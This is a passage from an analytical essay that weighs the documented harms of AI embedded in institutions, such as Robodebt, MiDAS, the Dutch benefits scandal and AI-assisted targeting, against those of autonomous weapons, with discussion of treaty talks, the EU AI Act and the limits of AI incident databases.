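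If the 157 deaths in Minab count as harm from embedded AI, embedded AI accounts for 207 deaths and autonomous weapons for 3. If they count as harm from autonomous weapons, the totals are 50 for embedded AI and 160 for autonomous weapons. If the strike was an ordinary targeting error that would have happened without Maven, the deaths belong on neither side, and the totals are 50 for embedded AI and 3 for autonomous weapons. The same facts can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how the strike is classified.

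Weighting the deaths by the chance that AI caused them could reduce this problem. If there was a 10% chance that the school would have survived without Maven, Minab adds about 16 deaths to whichever side it is counted on. Counting it on the weapons side brings that side's total to 19, and embedded AI leads under either classification. With these numbers, the classification changes which side leads only if the chance is above about 30%. The evidence so far isn't strong enough to say confidently whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

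The deaths caused by Lavender could outweigh every other harm in this comparison. By the time Abraham's investigation appeared, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 33,000 deaths in the war, without separating civilians from fighters. If 1% of those deaths would not have happened without Lavender, it caused about 330, twice as many as in Minab. The true share could be far higher, or it could be close to zero if the army would have bombed the same homes using a list its analysts compiled by hand.

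## Does fear of killer robots crowd out action on ordinary harms?

In early 2026 the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a cover with the words "Deadly Intelligence" above an AI-generated robot head, half human and half metal skull. The article covered drones over Ukraine, autonomous fighter jets and hackers who use language models, and compared the rise of AI with the invention of the atomic bomb. In their reply, *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026), Matthias Kettemann and Frederik Efferenn of HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, argue that the image of a killing machine hides the automated systems that already influence decisions about loans, jobs and public services. There they see "many creeping dangers" instead of a single existential one.

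Some critics claim that alarm about killer robots diverts action from the harms of embedded AI. Since ChatGPT appeared, most versions of this claim have been about alarm over human extinction, not drones. A clear example is the response to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. The letter, which more than 30,000 people signed, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. It cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who promptly objected to the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype", as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says in its summary that the harms of AI are "real and present" and blames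 the people and companies that deploy automated systems.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, accusing AI companies of publishing research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They listed wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care as the harms that deserve regulators' attention. They also compared language models to Magic 8 Balls. That comparison is less apt now, but their claim about regulatory attention does not depend on how capable the models are.

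Some critics add that companies profit from the fear. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) suggests that a company may describe its own model as frightening because awe at its abilities is "the best advertising money can't buy". This is plausible for a company that sells chatbots, but less so for killer robots, because the people who publicise them are mostly campaigners who want to ban them.

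### How the distraction is supposed to work

The argument needs roughly these steps:

1. People find a sudden, violent event easier to imagine than a slow or scattered harm.
2. Slow harms are also harder to notice, to trace to a cause and to measure.
3. Attention is limited, so more concern about killer robots leaves less for everything else.
4. Governments act on whatever gets the attention, so ordinary harms go unregulated.

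Psychologists have good evidence that vivid dangers come to mind more easily. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. People tended to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes and stroke. Similarly, a specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories of a superintelligent machine are easy to talk about but may not describe the greatest risk. It takes longer to explain what goes wrong when a computer divides somebody's income by 26 than to show a swarm of drones in a film.

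Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that harms that build up through everyday use of AI are hard to see, partly because no single moment draws attention to them. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, a tester can copy the answer and show it to others, but there is no single message to copy when a user slowly stops considering other people's views.

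It is also hard to establish the cause. If a person becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to the chatbot, or both. Li and colleagues cite a four-week experiment in which people who chose to use a chatbot more did worse. Because the researchers had not assigned the amount of use at random, they could not tell whether heavy use caused this. The conditions they did assign at random, such as the type of conversation, made no significant difference.

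The remaining difficulty is measuring these harms. A tester can score a dangerous answer as a pass or a fail, but to measure a change in someone's judgement, researchers must decide what counts as harm, how long to wait and what to compare it with. Even then, they can miss a group that did badly if they look only at the average.

Li's team calls the result "trajectory neglect", meaning people underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use. They ask that nobody treat a harm as minor because it is hard to see, but they do not rank these harms above catastrophic risks or assume that the two are equally severe. Their article is mostly about chatbots, but the reasons also apply to institutions. Each Robodebt letter looked like a private dispute over a debt, and Dutch researchers still disagree about how many families the childcare benefits scandal broke up.

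However, Li and colleagues explain why attention might be lopsided but don't measure whether it is. Ordinary harms can also become vivid once journalists or lawyers put the cases together. The Dutch government resigned over wrongly reclaimed childcare benefits, and Australia held a royal commission on its welfare debts. Autonomous weapons are also harder to observe than they appear in films. In Zaporizhzhia anyone could see the explosion, but investigators had to study computers from several drones to work out that software had probably chosen the target.

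### Do frightening stories make people care less about other harms?

Experiments can partly test whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, none of whom took part twice. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as biased decisions, or five about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

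In the first experiment, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised belief in immediate harms from AI by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered it. In the third and largest experiment, belief in immediate harms rose by only 0.12 points, and the researchers could not rule out chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

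In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale of how much they would matter if they occurred. After the same correction, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, which is more reliable because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one from each category. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction. That seems right, though reading about catastrophe could still have a small effect on how serious people think ordinary harms are.

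In every group of the third experiment, participants, including those who had read five frightening headlines, considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the evidence when it treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a minister with money for only one new inspectorate has to choose. Participants also read five headlines once, so the experiments don't show the effect of reading a newspaper every day for years. The frightening headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity in general, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about drones that select their own targets.

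*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly distinguishes between individuals and institutions. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutions shift their agendas, funding and expertise towards the more dramatic risks. It also cites researchers who think this shift has happened and has made documented harms less visible.

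Later research gives even less reason to think the public is preoccupied with catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raised concern more than those about extinction. The researchers, who want the public to press for stronger regulation, report that campaigns based on extinction have not produced lasting pressure. In a Pew Research Center survey, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. The reason this group gave most often, in their own words, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships.

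If, as these results suggest, ordinary harms already worry people more than killer robots do, vivid scenarios have not dominated public opinion. But campaigners who hope that alarm about killer robots will lead people to care about other problems may be starting with the less persuasive message.

### What would count as crowding out?

Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a year about armed drones and ten about benefit software that bills people for debts they don't owe. After a drone attack, it runs 60 about drones and 15 about the software. The software's share has fallen from half to a fifth, even though the paper runs more stories about it than before. The drone stories have crowded out coverage of the false debts only if the paper would otherwise have run more than 15 stories about the software. Critics who measure coverage usually show only a change in shares, which doesn't establish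 crowding out.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics say that such talk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for the wrong thing. Swoboda and colleagues checked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would distract anyone. They found little evidence that talk of extinction is a distraction. For example, ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives had power over policy long before people worried about AI.

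The researchers' best evidence about politicians comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He signed a weaker law on the largest models a year later, so the state ended up with laws on both issues. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but readers can check the laws.

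Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. A regulator worried about bias might make companies clean their training data, while one worried about losing control of AI might think this is useless and spend the money elsewhere.

A House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Then, in February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This is fairly good evidence that a public body can drop an ordinary harm from its agenda in favour of more dramatic ones. But the institute also took on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, and other British regulators could still act on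 discrimination.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Autonomous weapons are a vivid danger, yet governments have been slow to agree on a treaty about them. States first agreed to discuss them in 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Experts held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a formal group of government experts then took over.

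The group adopted its final report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened it by insisting on changes to widely supported passages. The final version dropped references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, as well as the requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign against these weapons, still considered the text good enough to start negotiations.

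In October the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 more in 2028 to draft a treaty on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, adds that 163 countries voted for a resolution on these weapons at the United Nations on 29 October. At the midpoint of the Geneva conference in November, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

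The conference ended at 4:30 on a Saturday morning with much less. ABC News reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The chief UN disarmament official called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically.

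The UN secretary-general and the Pope had both called for action, so lack of attention was not the obstacle. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member countries can block a decision. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). European diplomats said that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Countries that wanted a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared getting nothing.

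The American government had proposed five more years of work on voluntary guidelines. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the government's reasons: the laws of war already apply to these weapons, voluntary rules can be updated faster as technology changes, and autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. The last argument is worth considering, but the United States is also developing such weapons, and a slower process leaves it freer to do so.

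The attention claim is therefore weak as a prediction of what governments will do. Public fear put autonomous weapons on the agenda and kept them there for 13 years, but the states with the most to lose from a treaty could stop one. The talks are also unlikely to have used much of anyone's capacity to deal with ordinary harms. Even Schialer's plan involved only 30 days over two years, for disarmament diplomats who would not otherwise have been writing rules for benefit offices.

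### Civilian AI got laws first

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious law on ordinary uses of AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and most software that infers employees' emotions at work. It classes other systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who qualifies for public benefits. Developers of these systems must control the quality of their data, keep records, and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

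The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed earlier that year to postpone them. The main dates are now:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

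Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older high-risk systems comply. A benefit office could therefore use a flawed risk model for years before these duties apply to that model.

The rules for hiring and benefits were delayed by 16 months, and business pressure and slow work on technical standards explain that delay better than fear of catastrophe does. The Commission cited the unfinished standards, and companies had lobbied for relief from what they considered a costly law. A supporter of the attention claim could still point to the duties for general-purpose models, which took effect on time. Lawmakers added most of them in 2023, when warnings of extinction were in the news, and the strictest concern "systemic risk" from the most powerful models.

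The AI Act also has a gap unrelated to killer robots. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside that definition, although the Dutch risk model would probably be covered because it learned from past applications. One of the best-documented harms in this comparison might therefore be legal under the Act, and lawyers would have to challenge it under ordinary administrative law, as they did in Australia.

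The European record still counts against a strong form of the claim that fear of killer robots crowds out action on ordinary harms. Europe has a binding law on civilian AI, with large fines, while the only agreement on autonomous weapons is to keep talking. Europe might still have acted sooner or more strictly if newspapers had run fewer pictures of killer robots. That can't be observed, but the Commission wrote its list of high-risk uses two years before the extinction warnings of 2023, and lawmakers kept most of it.

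### What falls between the two sets of rules

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble calls international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. European lawmakers thus left military AI largely to negotiations like those in Geneva, where any country can block an agreement.

The Geneva talks, in turn, leave out software that only recommends targets, so neither set of rules covers it. The American military was using such a system when it struck the school in Minab. Kettemann and Efferenn note that in current wars armies use AI mainly to analyse intelligence, plan operations and speed up decisions. They think talk of killing machines distracts even from the diplomacy on autonomous weapons. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing a chance to connect their talks on autonomous weapons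 with wider discussions of military AI.

The attention claim may be strongest here. Fear of a machine that kills with no human involved has made having a human involved look like the solution, even if that person has 20 seconds to approve a target. If diplomats had started with AI-assisted targeting, they might have asked how long an officer must spend reviewing each target and who must check that the intelligence is current.

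Broader talks might have failed to produce a treaty. The governments that resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons, which few armies have used, would have had more reason to resist one on software they rely on every day. Popular images of robots probably influenced the narrow definition, but it also makes agreement a little less unlikely.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

One American dispute has involved both autonomous weapons and an institutional use of AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Mass surveillance is a form of embedded AI because the software extends work that intelligence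 agencies and police already did.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

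Anthropic made its demands on autonomous weapons and surveillance together and went to court rather than give up either, so in this case concern about weapons did not push surveillance aside. Russell worries that autonomous drones remove the need for pilots, who might refuse an order. The same worry applies to surveillance, because a government that wanted to watch millions of citizens once needed thousands of analysts, who might also refuse.

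This is only one case, and Anthropic has its own reputation and business to protect. Although the company was willing to fight the Pentagon, its two conditions covered only the most alarming uses. Neither would have prevented officers from using Claude to help draw up a target list that a person then approved, and Claude was reportedly part of the system that did so in Iran. The dispute also had nothing to do with benefit claims or job applications.

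### Can the two concerns help each other?

The Stop Killer Robots coalition does not accept that it competes with people who work on ordinary harms. It uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for institutions reducing people to data and then letting machines act on that data in ways that hurt people. In its view, an autonomous weapon is the extreme end of a practice that also includes biased policing software and automated welfare decisions. The coalition also lists race and gender among its main issues, because a system that makes more errors about some groups than others could do the same when it controls a weapon.

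The comparison has substance because the Dutch risk model and, by the Israeli officers' account, Lavender both turned people into scores, which somebody with little time or information then acted on. But unlike the people killed in Gaza, the Dutch parents could eventually go to court. A weapons treaty would also do nothing for those parents, so the similarity between the systems does not by itself mean that one remedy would work for both.

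Other scholars reject the division between present and future risks. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel over the 2023 pause letter as an emerging identity conflict between two groups of researchers. This helps explain why people who agree on much policy still accuse each other of distraction. Gebru and her co-authors, for example, agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including better ways to tell real media from synthetic. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's harms could make later catastrophes more likely.

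Fear may also be useful. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, point out that fear of nuclear war built public support for arms control and that international alarm helped produce the 1972 ban on biological weapons. They think anxiety about autonomous weapons could do the same. But their examples are all successes, and judging whether fear helps would also require counting the fears that led to nothing. So far these include the fear of autonomous weapons, since the Geneva talks have produced no treaty despite one of the most recognisable campaigns in modern disarmament.

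Fear of killer robots might still help indirectly if rules written for weapons also suited AI used in institutions. The best opportunity so far was the wording on explainable and traceable systems that was dropped from the Geneva text in September. An army bound by such wording would need to record why the software chose a target and who approved it. Dutch parents needed much the same records to find out why the tax authority had singled them out.

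## Which does more harm, and how could anyone tell?

Few agencies or armies publish records of why their software singled someone out, so nobody can add up the harm from embedded AI and from autonomous weapons and compare the totals. Better records alone would not settle the present-harm claim, because two people with the same files could reach opposite answers if one counted deaths in 2026 and the other counted everyone wronged since 2005.

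### What to count

Deaths are the easiest harm to compare, but counting only deaths ignores Michigan's 44,000 false fraud findings unless someone can show that a finding led to a death. Counting every loss of well-being requires a way to convert one kind of harm into another. If a government would spend A$5 million to prevent one death, the A$751 million that Australia wrongly collected under Robodebt would equal about 150 deaths, nearly as many as at the school in Minab. Few people would accept that comparison, because the government could refund the money but nobody can bring back the pupils. The A$751 million also leaves out the welfare recipients who killed themselves. It is better to count money, illness and deaths separately.

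Even the number of people affected depends on what counts as being affected. Robodebt notices went to 526,000 people. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) reports that 433,000 people had unlawful debts and that the government recovered money from 381,000 people.

Anyone tallying harms also has to choose what to compare the outcome with. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures how much worse off a person is than she would have been under some default action. Its example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Both drugs raise survival from 50% to 80%, but half of the people the second drug kills would have recovered without it. The second drug therefore harms 10% of patients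 and saves 40%, while the first harms nobody and saves 30%.

Randomised trials of hospital software usually measure only the net effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient in the other group. The dermatology experiment described earlier can separate harm from benefit, because each doctor answered before and after seeing the AI's answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that decision support software can do counterfactual harm only where the expert would have been right alone. By that standard, the dermatologists' software did harm in the 23 decisions where a doctor abandoned a right answer, and good in the 110 where a doctor corrected a wrong one.

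The result can depend on what we assume would have happened without the system. The Zaporizhzhia drone caused three deaths if the alternative was no attack, but its autonomy may have caused none if the alternative was an attack by a piloted drone. For Robodebt, the alternative was review by staff, who carried out about 20,000 income reviews a year before the scheme began. Had they continued at that pace for Robodebt's four years and four months and got every case wrong, they would have produced about 87,000 false debts. Automation therefore accounts for at least about 340,000 of the scheme's 433,000 false debts.

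Many harms also have several causes. Suppose the children in Minab would have lived if the intelligence had been current, if officials had heeded the warnings, or if Maven had not recommended the site. Each of these three failures then counts as a cause by the usual test, and a tally that attributes all 157 deaths to each one reaches 471. A stricter tally that included only harms caused mainly by AI would leave out Minab, and probably the Dutch benefits scandal too, since harsh rules caused most of the harm there.

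The comparison also depends on what period "today" covers. MiDAS stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in 2015, and Robodebt ended in 2019. A tally starting in January 2026 would omit both but include Zaporizhzhia and Minab. If it left out Minab for lack of proof that Maven made a difference, the best-documented deaths of the year would all be on the weapons side. But harm can outlast the software, as it has for Dutch children who are still in care. A window of about ten years seems fairer because slow harms take time to discover.

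Finally, one could subtract benefits from harms. Suppose a hospital program saves 300 patients and kills 100 others who would have lived without it, for a net gain of 200 lives. Richens and colleagues show how to give harm extra weight, and someone who thinks causing a death is four times as bad as failing to prevent one would score the same program at minus 100. If benefits count in full, embedded AI may well do more good than harm, and the present-harm claim would fail for a reason unrelated to weapons. Subtracting benefits would also lower the total for weapons, since Ukraine's automated interceptors probably save people from Russian drones.

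The most sensible way to read the present-harm claim is as a comparison between how the people harmed by AI are doing and how they would have done without it. Gains to other people are not subtracted, because a tumour found early in Sweden does not help an Australian with a false debt, and those who make the claim are mostly not asking whether AI is good overall. Benefits do matter when a hospital is deciding whether to keep the software.

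### What the incident databases count

Most statistics on AI harm come from two public collections. One, the AI Incident Database, has human editors and relies on submissions, mostly news articles. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, puts the database's totals at 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The annual total had stayed below 100 until 2022.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is larger because language models sort the news for it automatically. Its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. By 10 November the monitor held about 18,935 entries. Many of them are "hazards", which the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines as events that could plausibly lead to harm. When researchers checked earlier in the year, hazards made up 5,312 of 14,530 entries.

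Neither total reveals much about institutions or weapons. Of the two, the AI Incident Database gives the clearer breakdown by type. In Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, one of its editors sorts the 148 entries added from May to July 2026:

| Type of incident | New entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence operations | 25 |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 19 |
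| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual abuse and intimate images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or other personal harm | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector power and automated institutional decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Only the last two rows, with 13 entries between them, are mainly about embedded AI, although the others include a few more cases, such as a surgical navigation system. Most of the remaining entries involve neither embedded AI nor autonomous weapons. The same seems true of the whole database, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes around half of the incidents there to systems that generate video, voices or images. Stanford's 362 is therefore weak evidence that ordinary institutional software is more dangerous than weapons.

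Atherton warns that the groupings do not measure how often harms occur. The batch contains many incidents from Kosovo, for example, because Atherton searched the local press for older cases.

An entry can also cover an incident of almost any size. Two scams that used fake pictures of missing dogs are two entries, while the Minab strike and Robodebt are one entry each, so a count of entries gives the two scams the same weight as Minab and Robodebt combined. Robodebt is *Incident 57* in the AI Incident Database, with 39 news reports attached and a coder's note that the system was probably not AI.

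The OECD's monitor has similar problems. In November 2026 it listed as an incident an AI's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which he recovered. Its software also groups articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. A scandal that stayed in the news for years could therefore be a single entry in the other collection and dozens in the OECD's.

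Weighting incidents by severity would help. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* scores them from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten kinds of harm. But a language model assigns the scores from news reports, and the project has so far only spot-checked them, as *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges.

### More reports need not mean more harm

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, borrow a method from the study of epidemics. They point out that a raw count mixes three things, which one can write as:

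reported incidents = number of uses × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

A rising count of reported AI incidents could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested in it. To separate these explanations, Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, Americans who sought their help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

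They then used figures from OpenAI and data on web traffic to estimate the real numbers. About 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations went badly in 2024, and about 4 million of 12 million in 2025. Total harm by this measure rose by two-thirds, while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimates are rough because they assume other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. A bad reply is also not the same as an injury. But even if the estimates were a hundred times too high, there would have been 40,000 bad conversations in 2025, compared with only 12 entries.

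Falling counts can mislead too. According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reports of discrimination by AI fell in 2025. Employers and insurers probably didn't use less software that year, and a fall in reports is weak evidence that the software became fairer.

### What the press does not see

Before a harm enters a database, somebody has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell someone who will publish it. The database then has to pick up the story, and the story has to fit its definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues note that losses at these stages multiply. Suppose a fatal robotaxi crash has an 80% chance of passing each of the six stages, and a wrongly refused insurance claim has a 50% chance. The crash then has a 26% chance of being listed and the claim has a 1.6% chance, about 17 times lower. The 80% and 50% figures are invented,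 and the real gap could be much larger.

Slow harms are likely to be missed at nearly every stage of reporting. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that databases define an incident as a single event, so they seldom include harm that no single event caused. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, says growing dependency on chatbots is likely to be undercounted for the same reason. In Medicare Advantage, about 2.8 million refusals went unappealed in a single year. A reporter would struggle to make a story out of any one of them, even if the patient knew that software had played a part.

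*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) concludes that the AI Incident Database is incomplete and unrepresentative, partly because submitters send in only a small fraction of reported cases, almost all in English. Large companies get more attention than small ones, and companies have little reason to publicise their own failures. In a survey by Stanford and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported having AI incidents in 2025. If that rate held for just 100,000 organisations, 8,000 would have had at least one incident, more than twenty times the database's total for the year.

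Military secrecy hides harm from both institutional AI and autonomous weapons. Governments suppress some incidents for national security reasons, and the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used Maven. An army would also have good reason not to report that its autonomous drone had killed the wrong people. The incidents that do reach the press may be ones a state wants others to hear about. The OECD lists a North Korean test of an AI-guided torpedo as a hazard because state media announced it.

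UN casualty counts put a rough limit on part of this hidden toll. By the end of April 2025, UN monitors had counted at least 395 civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine. Even if one in ten of those deaths came from a drone that chose its own target without anyone recognising it, the total would be about 40. This estimate leaves out soldiers, other wars and everything since then, but it suggests that the unknown civilian victims in that period number in the tens at most. A death from an unrecognised autonomous drone still appears in casualty figures, though under the wrong cause, whereas an unjustified refusal of treatment may not be recorded anywhere. Counts based on press reports therefore probably understate the harm from embedded AI by more than they understate the harm from autonomous weapons.

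### The cases side by side

The table compares the better-documented cases without combining them into one number. Confidence refers to whether the software, AI or not, made a difference to the harm.

| Case | People affected | Severity | Confidence in the software's causal role | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | Mostly money and distress; some suicides | High, but probably not AI | Refunds possible; deaths and some illness permanent |
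| Dutch childcare benefits | 43,753 recognised victims, perhaps far fewer real ones | Heavy debts; some children taken into care | Low to medium; harsh rules did much of the damage | Money repayable; years apart are not |
| MiDAS | About 44,000 false fraud findings | Debts with large penalties; some bankruptcies | High, but probably not AI | Mostly refundable |
| nH Predict | Unknown | Care cut short; high bills | Disputed in court | Bills repayable; lost recovery may not be |
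| Lavender | Unknown; up to 37,000 people listed | Death | Medium; the army denies the main allegation | None |
| Minab | At least 157 killed | Death | Low | None |
| Zaporizhzhia | 3 killed | Death | High that software guided the drone; low that a pilot would have spared them | None |

Robodebt affected by far the most people. Lavender and Minab are the most severe cases, but the evidence about what the software contributed is much weaker. No case in the table is both very deadly and well established as the fault of software.

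The answer also depends on whether crude automation counts. If it counts on both sides, the comparison includes Robodebt and MiDAS, but also landmines. Embedded AI then easily accounts for more people wronged and more money taken, while weapons probably account for more deaths because of landmines.

If crude automation is excluded from both sides, the confirmed toll from autonomous weapons falls to about three. Embedded AI almost certainly still harms more people, through biased medical rankings, wrongful refusals of care and similar errors, although the evidence is thinner without the two large debt scandals. Whether it also causes more deaths depends on AI-assisted targeting. It does if Lavender led to even a few dozen deaths in Gaza that would not otherwise have happened. That seems likely if the officers' accounts are broadly right, but nobody has shown it.

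### Rare disasters

Someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons could accept all of this and still object that past harm is the wrong way to judge a danger, because some dangers do almost nothing for decades and then kill a great many people at once. In July 1945, for example, nuclear weapons had not yet killed anyone in war.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that embedded AI causes 500 deaths a year. Suppose also that autonomous weapons kill almost nobody in a normal year but could kill 100,000 people in one attack. The expected number of deaths is the probability of the attack multiplied by its toll, so the two dangers are equal when:

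probability × 100,000 = 500

The probability is then 0.5% a year, or one attack every 200 years on average. At 2% a year, the weapons would cause 2,000 expected deaths a year, four times as many as embedded AI. At 0.01%, they would cause 10.

Nobody can say which of these probabilities is closest to the truth, because there has never been such an attack and a short period without one is weak evidence. Even if the true chance were 25% a year, ten years would pass without an attack about 6% of the time. Ruling out a chance of 0.5% a year with the usual statistical confidence would take about 600 years without an attack, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout. The risk will change, because drones are getting cheaper and their software is improving.

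Expert judgement could fill some of the gap, but Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The range from 0.01% to 2% spans a factor of 200. Deliberate attacks are especially hard to estimate because attackers don't announce their plans and failed attempts often go unreported. Mengesha's team could not classify the trend even for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, which are common.

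The assumed toll is at least as uncertain. If each drone killed one person, an attack on this scale would need at least 100,000 working drones. At $500 each, their computers alone would cost $50 million, which very few attackers other than states could afford. A state that wanted to kill so many people could also use bombs or artillery. If half the victims would have died that way anyway, the drones would add only 50,000 deaths, and the break-even probability would double to 1%. The figure of 500 deaths a year from embedded AI is also invented, and embedded AI could also cause disasters, such as a mistaken target recommendation that starts a wider war.

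The present-harm claim can therefore be true while weapons still deserve a large share of money and attention. It covers harm that has already happened, but a government deciding what to fund should ask how much future harm each option would prevent. Suppose better checks on institutional software would prevent 5% of the 500 deaths, or 25 a year. A treaty that lowered the yearly chance of the attack from 0.5% to 0.4% would prevent 100 expected deaths a year. But if the states with the largest drone forces refused to sign and the treaty lowered the chance only to 0.49%, it would prevent only 10. The checks would then be the better choice, even without counting the false debts and refused care they might also prevent.

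## Could gradual integration itself end in catastrophe?

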